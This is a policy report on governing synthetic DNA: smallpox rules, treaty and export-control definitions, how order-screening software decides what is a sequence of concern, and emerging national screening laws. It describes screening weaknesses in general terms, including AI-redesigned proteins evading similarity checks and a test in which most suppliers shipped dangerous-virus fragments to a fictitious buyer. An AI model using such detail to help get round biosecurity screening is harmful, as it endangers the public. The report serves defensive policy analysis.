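WHO's advisory committee revised the rules in January 2016, after the advisers concluded that DNA synthesis had increased the risk of smallpox returning. Laboratories now need permission to express a variola gene (get cells to make the protein it encodes), according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016). The committee also urged governments to write the rules into their biosafety regulations. The revision kept the 20 percent cap and the ban on making live virus from DNA, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). WHO was still citing the revised rules in November 2023.

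The rules have had some practical effect. In January 2014, South Africa destroyed its stored fragments of variola DNA in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. But laboratories can follow the rules only if they know what they have stored. In June of that year, 16 old vials labelled as variola or suspected of containing it were found in an American facility outside the authorised centre, and six held live virus.

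Synthesis has also changed the long argument over whether to destroy the last stocks of variola virus. WHO's advisers pointed out that destruction would no longer be final, because someone could recreate the virus. In 2024 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, endorsed keeping the stocks for research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The Assembly plans to review the question by 2029.

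### Virus, fragment and file under the BWC

Unlike WHO's rules, the BWC is binding, and how far it applies to synthetic DNA depends on its test of peaceful purpose. The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review it, and in 1986 they declared that it covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones, whatever the method of production. Later declarations, including those of 2006 and 2016, also cover altered agents and the components of agents. These declarations don't amend the treaty, but they are good evidence of how the parties interpret it.

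A virus that a state builds from synthetic DNA therefore has the same legal status as one taken from a patient. Either is lawful in suitable quantities for vaccine research and illegal in a weapons programme.

The legal status of a DNA fragment is less clear. A fragment cannot infect anyone, and most are ordinary research material. But if a state makes pieces of a dangerous virus to build a weapon, the pieces are arguably components of an agent, and making them is part of developing one. The state would probably be in breach before it had a working virus, although its intention would be very hard to prove at that stage.

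The BWC does not forbid anyone to publish or store a genome, because a digital file is neither a biological agent nor, in the ordinary sense, a component of one. It does forbid states to assist other states "in any way" in making biological weapons, which would include sending a sequence to another government's weapons programme. The treaty therefore restricts certain uses of sequence information but not its possession, which is sensible for genomes that researchers have already published.

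### A licence to send genes abroad

Export controls are more specific. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 governments, agrees on common lists of materials useful for chemical or biological weapons. Members require exporters to obtain licences for these materials, which restricts exports without banning them. The Group itself cannot fine or prosecute anyone.

Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated 27 March, covers listed agents whether they are natural, modified or newly synthesised. It also covers genetic elements, such as genomes and smaller pieces of DNA that carry genes, including those that a company has made chemically. The test depends on where the gene comes from:

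- For a listed virus, any gene specific to that virus is enough.
- For a listed bacterium or fungus, the gene must be specific to it and must also be a significant hazard or be capable of making another organism more able to cause disease.
- For a listed toxin, the DNA must encode the toxin or one of its subunits.

The extra condition for bacteria and fungi is reasonable, because they have thousands of genes and most only keep the cell alive. The rule for viruses is simpler to apply but also covers harmless genes. Members clarified in March 2022 that the virus rule extends to any gene specific to a controlled virus. The United States added the change to its export rules in January 2023 (Federal Register, 2023).

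The word "specific" is hard to apply to smallpox. According to the National Academies' report, researchers can identify nearly 90 percent of variola's predicted genes in related viruses. Many of those genes differ somewhat from one virus to another, and the Australia Group doesn't define how different a gene must be to count as specific to variola, so exporters and licensing officials have to decide.

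The Group's examples of genetic elements are all physical things, so the control does not cover a sequence file. The Group has separate controls on technology for producing listed agents, but these exempt information in the public domain.

### Eighty-five percent of smallpox

In 2004 the United States made it a crime to knowingly make, possess or transfer variola virus without the authority of its health secretary. The U.S. Code defines variola virus as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that has "more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of variola major or variola minor. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison, or life if the crime causes a death.

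The 85 percent threshold soon worried scientists because variola has close relatives, including cowpox and vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccines. The health department told government lawyers that experts disagreed on how to measure similarity, and that these relatives might pass 85 percent under at least one method. If vaccinia counted as a derivative, researchers would risk long prison sentences, as would doctors who gave the vaccine.

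The Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) rejected that reading. The department concluded that a derivative must be something people have made from variola or its components, so the law doesn't cover natural relatives, however similar. It reasoned that Congress wanted to stop weapons with no legitimate private use and had no reason to ban vaccine research. It also relied on the principle that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused.

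The opinion protected the vaccine makers but did not settle how to calculate the percentage, so prosecutors would still have to choose a method for an engineered virus near the threshold. The government's biosecurity advisory board had already recommended repealing the law in December 2006, because it thought that sequence similarity alone could not define an agent meaningfully. That criticism is reasonable, but it does not apply to the first part of the definition, which depends on what a virus can do.

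The 85 percent threshold also looks arbitrary given how little smallpox varies naturally. According to the National Academies' report, two variola strains differ by at most about 700 single letters, or 0.4 percent of the genome, plus about 90 insertions or deletions. A much higher threshold would still identify every known strain. The lower one can catch a heavily altered virus, but it comes close to variola's harmless relatives.

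### Three ways to draw the line

Suppose a company in Brazil orders a variola gene 1,200 base pairs long from an American supplier, for use in a diagnostic test. WHO's rules require approval for the order because the gene is longer than 500 base pairs, even though it is less than one percent of the genome. The supplier would also need an export licence if the gene is specific to variola. The BWC permits the order because the purpose is peaceful, and the American smallpox law does not apply because a single gene is not a virus.

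The same rules treat a file, a fragment and a working smallpox virus very differently.

| Rule | Sequence file | DNA fragment | Working virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO smallpox rules | No limit | 20 percent cap, and approval to make more than 500 base pairs | Only at two centres; nobody may make it from DNA |
| BWC | Lawful to hold, but not to send to another state's weapons programme | Probably banned if meant for a weapon | Banned without a peaceful justification |
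| Australia Group | Outside the genetic-elements control | Export licence if it carries a controlled gene | Export licence |
| US smallpox law | Outside the definition | Outside the definition by itself | Crime without federal authority |

WHO's limit on the share of the variola genome a laboratory may hold is the easiest to calculate, because the laboratory can add up the lengths of its pieces. But length is a poor measure of danger, since a gene that matters for disease counts no more than an equally long stretch that does not. The method also suits variola much better than other threats, because variola's genome is unusually large, and a fifth of it is useful for research but still far from a complete virus. A limit based on a percentage of the organism's genome would make no sense for a toxin that comes from one gene.

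A list of organisms can cover many threats at once, and exporters can look up a name. The list needs regular revision, as the CWC's schedules do, and members of the Australia Group removed a virus from their list in March 2026. The percentage in the American law can apply to an altered virus that has no name yet, but the result depends on how the sequences are compared and doesn't directly measure harm.

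Each method therefore needs some judgement about function or purpose. The Australia Group already includes such a judgement for bacteria, and the American law does so by referring to human smallpox. The share and the percentage work best as warning signs that prompt a closer look. Governments and companies use sequences of concern in the same way when they screen DNA orders.

### A line around all mirror bacteria

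Some scientists want to ban mirror organisms before anyone has made one. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would have the opposite form.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support work towards creating them, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

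The forbidden feature of a mirror organism is its physical form, which a laboratory could test for without knowing the organism's species or genome. A list or a percentage would not work because a mirror gene can have the same written sequence as an ordinary one, since the letters do not show which way round the molecules are.

The BWC would cover mirror bacteria made as weapons, because it applies to artificial agents, but it would not stop a scientist from making them out of curiosity or for industry. The proposed red line would ban making them for any purpose. This is easier to justify than a similar ban on smallpox DNA, because no vaccine maker or hospital depends on mirror bacteria today.

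The hardest limit to set on mirror-life research is the point at which it comes too close to creating a living cell. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists calling for limits did not ask to ban them. A binding rule would have to specify which steps between a single mirror protein and a self-copying bacterium would remain lawful. By late 2026 governments had not written such a rule into a treaty, so the limit depended on researchers and funders choosing to respect it.

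## How could a dangerous DNA sequence be defined precisely enough to screen for?

A DNA order does not show whether someone copied the sequence from a listed virus or a harmless relative, or generated it with a design program. The supplier therefore needs a rule for calculating whether a sequence falls into a legal category, such as "gene of a controlled organism". The US health department (HHS) sets out such a rule in detail in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

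### From an order to a decision

Suppose a laboratory orders a gene of 1,200 letters. The software first cuts the order into overlapping windows. If each window is 200 letters long, the first covers letters 1 to 200, the second covers letters 2 to 201, and so on, which makes 1,001 windows. If each window were 50 letters long, there would be 1,151.

The software then compares each window with databases of known sequences, such as the public archive GenBank. It compares them both as DNA and as protein, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026). Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for an amino acid, a building block of proteins. Several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so comparing proteins reveals similarities that comparing letters might miss. Reading can start at the first, second or third letter of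 either strand, so the software checks six possible translations. A window of 200 letters corresponds to 66 amino acids.

In the third step, the software finds the known sequence with the highest percentage of identical letters, which decides the result under the method that HHS calls Best Match. A window that is 99 percent identical to a harmless soil bacterium and 96 percent identical to a listed relative is not a sequence of concern, but it would be if the percentages were reversed. HHS applies this rule even when the best match is weak, so a window with no close match still counts as belonging to its nearest known relative. Suppliers may use any other method they judge at least as good, and some flag only matches above a set threshold.

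The fourth step clears harmless genes, such as those a listed bacterium uses to copy its DNA or break down sugar. HHS suggests that suppliers keep a "pass list" of these genes. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, 2024) describes the Common Mechanism, a tool that combines the same tasks. It looks for known sequences of concern, finds the best match among regulated pathogens, and identifies benign genes that it can clear.

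The remaining orders go to a human reviewer, who looks at the customer. The reviewer may ask for a research plan, past publications, or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. If doubts remain, HHS wants the supplier to refuse the order and contact the FBI. This procedure splits the weapons treaties' test of peaceful purpose between the software, which examines the material, and the reviewer, who examines why the customer wants it.

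### Chance matches and false alarms

A window of 50 letters is long enough to make chance matches very unlikely. Each position can hold any of four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible windows. If one random window is compared with a database of a trillion letters, the expected number of exact matches is about 10^12 divided by 1.3 × 10^30, or 8 × 10^-19. A million orders of about 1,000 letters each would contain roughly a billion windows, and the expected number of chance matches among all of them would still be below one in a billion. Even if the software accepted up to five wrong letters in each window, the expected number across all the orders would be less than one.

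False alarms therefore come mostly from shared ancestry. Related organisms inherit the same basic genes, and a short window may contain none of the differences between their versions. If two versions of a gene differ at 2 percent of their letters, scattered at random, the chance that a 200-letter window is identical in both is 0.98^200, or just under 2 percent. For a 50-letter window, it is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Shorter windows help the software detect a short controlled stretch inside a longer harmless one, but many more of them are identical in related organisms and so cannot show which organism a sequence belongs to.

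Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work, because malicious orders are so rare. Suppose one order in a million is malicious. If the software flags that order and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers have to check about 10,000 orders to find the malicious one. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working full time for a year. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce that to 500 hours, so a good pass list is very useful to a supplier.

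Better software will still flag some lawful orders. A vaccine company, for example, may order a gene that does come from a dangerous virus. The software should flag that order, and only the customer check can clear it.

### Origin, resemblance or function

Governments and researchers use three definitions of a sequence of concern. The oldest covers sequences from an organism or toxin on a control list. A second covers sequences similar to those, and the broadest covers any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whatever its source. The choice of definition affects some DNA orders much more than others.

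| Ordered sequence | Comes from a listed organism | Resembles a listed sequence | Contributes to disease or toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-digesting gene of a listed bacterium | Flag | Flag only if no unlisted relative is as close | Clear |
| Gene of unknown function found only in a listed virus | Flag | Flag | Undecided |
| Toxin gene from an unlisted organism | Clear | Clear, unless it resembles a listed toxin | Flag |
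| New design that acts like a listed toxin but resembles nothing known | Clear | Clear | Flag, if anyone can recognise the function |

Lawyers are familiar with definitions by origin, because export controls and criminal laws already name organisms. But software cannot directly determine which organism a sequence came from, so suppliers have to infer this from the sequence's resemblance to known ones. In practice, the first two definitions are therefore largely the same. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024) notes that export rules offer few details on how a supplier can determine whether a sequence is dangerous or regulated.

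The definition by function comes closest to what people fear and would remove many pointless flags on ordinary bacterial genes, but it is the hardest to turn into software. American officials have tried to move towards it while keeping their lists.

### The American wording since 2010

Chemists showed in 2002 that they could synthesise poliovirus, and a few years later private groups developed screening software for voluntary use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The US government published a draft of its own guidance in 2009 (HHS, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*) and the final guidance in October 2010. That guidance concerned double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs and sequences unique to regulated agents, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page by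 ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

| Document | Molecules and minimum length | What counts as a sequence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Double-stranded DNA, 200 base pairs | Sequences unique to regulated agents |
| 2023 guidance | All DNA and RNA, 200 letters, falling to 50 within three years | Best matches to regulated agents and, once practical, other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
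| 2024 framework | All DNA and RNA, 200 letters, then 50 from 13 October 2026 | Best matches to regulated agents, with efforts to add harmful functions from the same date |
| 2026 policy | DNA and RNA, 50 letters | What a federal list and algorithm identify |

HHS widened the guidance in October 2023 partly because laboratories had become better at building long sequences from very short pieces and could convert RNA into DNA and back, so it made little sense to check only long double strands. HHS also concluded that lists of regulated organisms omit some risks. It kept the lists as the minimum and asked suppliers to add other harmful sequences "as soon as it is practical to do so". A sequence counts as harmful if published experiments have verified that it directly harms a host or, where there are no experiments, if it resembles a sequence with a verified harmful effect.

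The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) turned most of this advice into conditions for selling to federally funded laboratories. It also tightened the exception for shared genes. The 2023 guidance exempted a regulated agent's sequence if it was "also found" in an unregulated organism, whereas the framework required the unregulated organism to have an identical sequence, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. Suppliers could exempt bacterial and fungal genes that nobody could reasonably connect with disease, but they could not exempt any sequence from a regulated virus. The rule for viruses is cautious because viruses have few genes and scientists have more trouble telling which of them are irrelevant to disease.

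The framework suggested three criteria for harmful functions: scientific evidence that the sequence contributes to disease or toxicity, how widely people know what it does, and how easily someone could misuse it. The last two depend partly on people's knowledge and skill, so whether a sequence should count as dangerous can change while the sequence stays the same.

The framework's authority became uncertain after President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025 and a new order that May called for a revised or replacement text within 90 days. Shortly before the October 2026 deadline, the lawyer Ram (2026) wrote in Law360 that the standard was about to move "from resemblance to function" although the government had not issued the guidance needed to apply it. Ram overstated the change, since the framework only asked suppliers to "make efforts" to screen for additional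 harmful sequences, but was right that suppliers had no official way to tell when they had done enough.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will write screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Once fully in effect, the policy will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI expects the policy to be fully in effect in October 2027.

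Putting one agency in charge of both the list and the algorithm is a bigger change than shortening the window. Until now, suppliers have read a written definition and chosen software that seemed to fit it. If NIST's algorithm is used to determine which orders the rule covers, a supplier can know before shipping whether an order is covered. But a software update could then change the rule's scope, and most of the people affected couldn't judge the update.

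### Why function is harder to define

Software can measure how similar two DNA sequences are from the sequences alone, but a gene's function also depends on the organism that carries it, the other genes it works with, and the host it enters. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern and Its Relevance* points out that separating functions related to disease from harmless molecular abilities "is not simple", although some people had suggested that existing pathogen databases already contain the answer.

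One difficulty is defining "contributes to disease." If scientists delete a gene that a bacterium needs to digest its food, the bacterium grows poorly and may stop causing illness. In that sense the gene contributes to disease, but putting it into a harmless bacterium would not make that bacterium dangerous. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), a set of recommendations from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes excluding such genes. For bacteria and fungi, it would count only genes that published experiments have shown to give or increase the ability to cause disease.

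Broad functional categories, by contrast, cover too much. Participants at a workshop recorded in *Testing Sequence Screening* suggested categories such as adherence, invasion and immune subversion. Many harmless gut bacteria adhere to the intestine, so a rule against every adherence gene would flag research on ordinary digestion. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a research programme on detecting AI-enabled threats, argues that a usable definition must combine the function with the organism it comes from and its potential as a weapon.

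A rule also has to deal with genes whose function nobody knows. Godbold, Ternus and colleagues argued in 2025 that screeners must treat such sequences as harmless unless they come from viruses. A non-viral order would be flagged only if its best match had a harmful function demonstrated in the published literature. This would spare reviewers many flags, since biologists have not worked out what many bacterial genes do. However, screeners could recognise a danger only after somebody had studied it and published the findings. That seems acceptable for obscure genes from familiar bacteria, which an attacker would have little reason to choose, but less so for a newly discovered pathogen.

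An unclear definition places much of the burden on suppliers. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) explains that cautious suppliers may lose customers who think their orders are harmless, and that regulators may disagree with permissive suppliers. *ADAPT* attributes "regulatory paralysis" to the lack of a workable definition, because governments cannot enforce a rule about function until they can say which functions it covers.

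### Proteins that resemble nothing known

AI design tools make resemblance to known threats a less reliable guide to danger because they can propose proteins that do the same job as a natural one but have a different sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that similarity-based screening was worse at detecting AI-redesigned proteins, and that updated software recovered most of the loss. The updated software still needs some resemblance to a known threat.

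HHS had already warned in 2023 that an order might match no known sequence. Such orders often have innocent purposes, such as storing digital files in DNA or providing artificial sequences for laboratory equipment, so treating them all as dangerous would not work. HHS instead encouraged suppliers to develop software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein would do.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) judged widespread functional screening not yet feasible because the necessary databases were scarce, small and expensive to build. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) was more optimistic. It argued that a model could learn the patterns behind a function without having seen every sequence that performs it, because only a small share of the immense number of possible proteins fold and do anything useful, and physics and chemistry constrain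 that share.

Abel and colleagues want to use such models alongside similarity-based screening. They would begin with toxins, which they consider the most tractable targets, then move on to more complex functions of pathogens. This order makes sense because a toxin's effect may come from a single protein, while an infection depends on many genes working together. Secure research institutions would produce the training data, and companies would use the finished models to check orders.

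The proposal does not solve the problem of definition. Abel and colleagues list standard definitions of "functions of concern" among the open challenges, along with better ways to evaluate the models and more experiments on hazardous functions. Someone must also choose a threshold for flagging sequences, because a model produces only a probability. If a new model had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it could send up to 10,000 more of the million orders to reviewers.

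### How well do the tools agree?

As late as 2023, screening software had no widely available performance benchmarks, according to *Safety by design*. NIST then built a test set from the existing screening recommendations and sent it to tool developers without the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool that defined or detected sequences of concern differently from the rest.

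These are good results for a baseline, but they do not show how the tools would perform against a determined adversary. They also do not show how many false alarms a supplier would see, because real orders contain a far smaller share of dangerous sequences than a test set does. Mackelprang recommended that assessments use only sequences that clearly meet the definition. That is a fair way to decide whether a supplier passes, but high scores on clear cases are little evidence of how a tool would handle disputed ones.

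*Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, a 2026 paper by Tessa Alexanian, Jacob Beal and colleagues, examined the disputes through a larger comparison. The researchers ran four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences from pathogens and toxins on the Australia Group's export-control lists, their unlisted relatives, common laboratory organisms and artificial constructs. The systems agreed on more than 80 percent of the sequences. The researchers then asked experts and other interested parties to help write a rubric for the rest.

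Alexanian and Beal report that the rubric reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 percent for controlled viruses but by only 10.7 percent across the whole collection. If a fifth of the collection was disputed at the start, almost 18 percent would still be disputed afterwards. The difference between the two reductions suggests that experts can settle the status of dangerous viruses fairly quickly, while the much larger number of bacterial genes will take years of laboratory work.

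Agreement between screening tools is also weaker evidence that they are right than it looks. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi observe in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that weaknesses tend to appear in several tools at once, because the tools depend on the same public data and biological knowledge. If a public database labels a gene wrongly, several tools may agree on the wrong answer.

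NTI reports that under the 2026 policy NIST will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers, testing them as an attacker might. Those tests should be more informative than a fixed test set if NIST has the money to repeat them, but the policy makes the agency's duties subject to available funding.

### Who should keep the list?

In 2023, HHS told each supplier to define and document its own criteria. This lets companies adapt quickly, but it also rewards loose criteria, because the company with the loosest criteria loses the fewest orders.

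Beal, of the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, and Alexanian, of the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, argued in 2025 that industry should write a common standard first. The blog post *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) summarises their reasons. Two decades of advocacy had not led any government to build a database of sequences of concern. Security officials might also set the standard so strictly that it hampered research, and customers could then order from another country.

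Their solution is to sort sequences into those that suppliers should flag, those they need not flag, and those still in dispute. An industry analysis found that experts agreed on about 76 percent of test sequences and disputed 5 percent, while the rest were too poorly studied to classify. Regulators could begin enforcing the agreed classifications without waiting for the rest. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of companies and other specialists founded in 2024, released its first standards on this basis in September 2025, covering viruses with pandemic potential and regulated toxins.

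Sorting sequences in this way is the most practical proposal so far because it does not require the science to be settled. Industry control is harder to defend. Every flag takes staff time and delays orders, so companies have a reason to leave doubtful sequences in the disputed group. If they wrongly cleared a sequence, the public would bear most of the harm.

The November 2026 policy gives the final decision to NIST. According to CongressDocket's summary, a Senate bill, S. 3741, would base screening on a list kept under Commerce Department rules. NIST could still take most of its technical content from the consortium. A public agency would then be accountable for the result, and people who work with the sequences every day would do much of the classifying.

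### A public list or a secret one

Many control lists are public, including the Australia Group's list and the CWC's schedules of chemicals, but a would-be attacker would learn little from a name alone. A database that links thousands of particular sequences to the harm they do would help more, by saving the attacker much of the work of searching the scientific literature. HHS warned in 2023 that bringing all such sequences together creates a security risk. It recommended encryption, access controls and checks on the reliability of the staff who handle the database.

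Publishing the list is riskiest for the entries that a functional definition adds. Sequences from regulated agents are already easy to associate with danger, but an obscure gene from an unlisted organism may attract attention only because it is on the list. The 2024 framework's second criterion makes this circular because it gives weight to how widely known a sequence's function is, and publishing the list would spread that knowledge.

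Keeping the list secret also causes problems. If a supplier refuses a scientist's order, the scientist cannot show that the list entry that blocked it is wrong without seeing it. Outside biologists cannot correct mistakes in the list, although errors in shared data are a known weakness of screening tools. A foreign government would have to make its own companies follow a list that it could not read and that another country could change. It might reasonably suspect that some entries protected a commercial rival.

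Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) defend a narrower kind of secrecy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. They want policies and disclosures to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is easier to justify than a secret definition, because customers need to know what the rule covers but not which suppliers apply it badly.

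Governments could publish the organisms, the functional categories, the evidence required for an entry and the list of harmless genes. They would restrict only the detailed links between unlisted sequences and their effects. Reviewers from several countries could inspect the restricted part and hear appeals from customers whose orders were refused. Other governments could then check the entries before adopting them. Each additional reviewer would increase the risk of a leak, so the restricted part would have to stay small.

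## Who has to screen DNA orders, and what would a worldwide rule add?

In December 2026, the United States, the European Union, Britain and China lacked a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The closest is the American National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. It includes certification, testing and penalties, but covers only purchases by people and organisations that receive federal money for life-science research.

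### A federally funded order, step by step

According to NTI, a university laboratory with a federal grant may buy genes only from a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". The same condition applies to any partner that receives part of the grant.

To qualify, the supplier must run orders of 50 letters or more through a screener that NIST, the federal measurement agency, has verified. It must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. Investigators could then use the records to find out who bought what if a suspicion arises long after the DNA has arrived.

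If the software flags an order, the screener reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. The 2024 framework asked only suppliers to report. Direct reporting by the screener makes it harder for a supplier to overlook a flagged order from a good customer, but it could swamp the authorities with false alarms about lawful research. NIST has yet to standardise the procedures, so it can still decide how thoroughly flagged orders are checked before they are reported.

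If the laboratory makes the gene on its own benchtop synthesiser instead, it must buy that machine from a certified supplier too, and the machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Limited offline use is possible under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of such machines, not their later use.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to have their purchasing offices block uncertified sellers. The policy also ties compliance to federal payments for the purposes of the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

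These duties take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*. The last stage therefore falls on about 11 October 2027. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium had wanted a faster start. In its June 2025 recommendations, Mackelprang proposed that grant recipients buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside test of their sequence screening by 1 January 2026.

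Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. His doubt is serious because NIST's testing is the main difference between the new policy and the old one, under which suppliers vouched for themselves.

### The company next door

A start-up funded entirely by investors can order the same gene from any company it likes. The White House can set conditions on government grants, but requiring every seller to screen orders would generally need an act of Congress. The policy includes a request that officials implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that there is no mechanism to enforce this. Certified suppliers can choose whether to screen their private customers as well.

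*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, which leaves it exempt from the screening requirement. The May 2025 executive order that led to NSTM-6 aimed to bring that research under screening too. A later president can also rewrite the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years.

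Congress could close the gap by passing S. 3741, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of which federal agencies have authority over biosecurity and where they leave gaps. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

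The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one law that covers every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether the buyer is American or foreign. Commerce would have a year to issue the rules and would review them every two years. NTI hopes for enactment early in the next Congress. That is ambitious, because bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Two Senate bills on gene synthesis from 2023 expired that way.

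On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in a letter published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which notes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA companies and very little on AI developers. That makes the AI executives' support less surprising, but synthesis companies such as Twist and Ginkgo, which would have to do the screening, have also endorsed legislation.

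US states can act without Congress. A 2022 California statute covers gene synthesis purchases by the state's two public university systems, and in February 2026 Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864, a bill on providers and equipment makers. A New York bill dates from January 2025. Mehta and Hopkins list both measures as bills rather than statutes. A California law on providers could matter well beyond the state if companies preferred one procedure for the whole country, but it would also give suppliers another definition to follow.

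### What other governments require

The European Commission proposed the broadest rule on 16 December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. It would apply to all businesses that sell or manufacture nucleic acids in the European Union, regardless of who pays for the research. National authorities would audit these businesses, more often or more closely where the risk was higher, and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

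According to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, the proposal also includes reports of suspicious transactions and screening built into benchtop machines. They count the EU and New Zealand among the "adopters" of screening, which is premature because neither had passed its law.

| | Status | Who is covered | Checks | Penalties |
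|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSTM-6) | Binding policy, fully in effect October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and through them their suppliers | Orders, customers, benchtop jobs | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
| European Union | Proposed law | All sellers and manufacturers in the EU | Orders, suspicious transactions, benchtop machines | Up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue |
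| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Suppliers and users | Orders, customers, benchtop machines | None |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | Providers, which would need approval | Orders, customers, benchtop machines | Offences for non-compliance |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though some large firms have joined an industry scheme | Set by that scheme | None |

New Zealand's screening rules are part of a larger Gene Technology Bill, which has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. As far as the record shows, few people objected to the screening itself, but it cannot become law until politicians settle that dispute. The British guidance has almost the same scope as the EU proposal, but there is no means of enforcing the guidance.

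China matters most among the countries without a rule because it has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Mehta and Hopkins say that India has no screening policy either, and attribute the absence in both countries to weaker diplomatic contact with Washington, but they offer little evidence for this. Zakaria and colleagues say that most governments in much of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have simply never discussed screening, rather than rejected it.

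### What companies do without being told

Most screening today is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members include the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke, has had a common protocol since 2009. The protocol gives members the same thresholds for a match, steps for handling doubtful orders and rules on keeping records, so that a customer refused by one member should also be refused by the others. Members attest to their own compliance.

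Self-attestation did poorly in at least one test. Zakaria and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory and ordered pieces of DNA from a dangerous virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test. The pieces were not regulated, so these companies had not broken the law, but a customer check seems to serve little purpose if a buyer with no laboratory can pass it.

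In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for many industries, added a more formal standard, ISO 20688-2. It is the first standard that countries have negotiated globally to set requirements for screening synthetic DNA orders. Companies can adopt it and cite it to customers, but governments don't have to make it compulsory.

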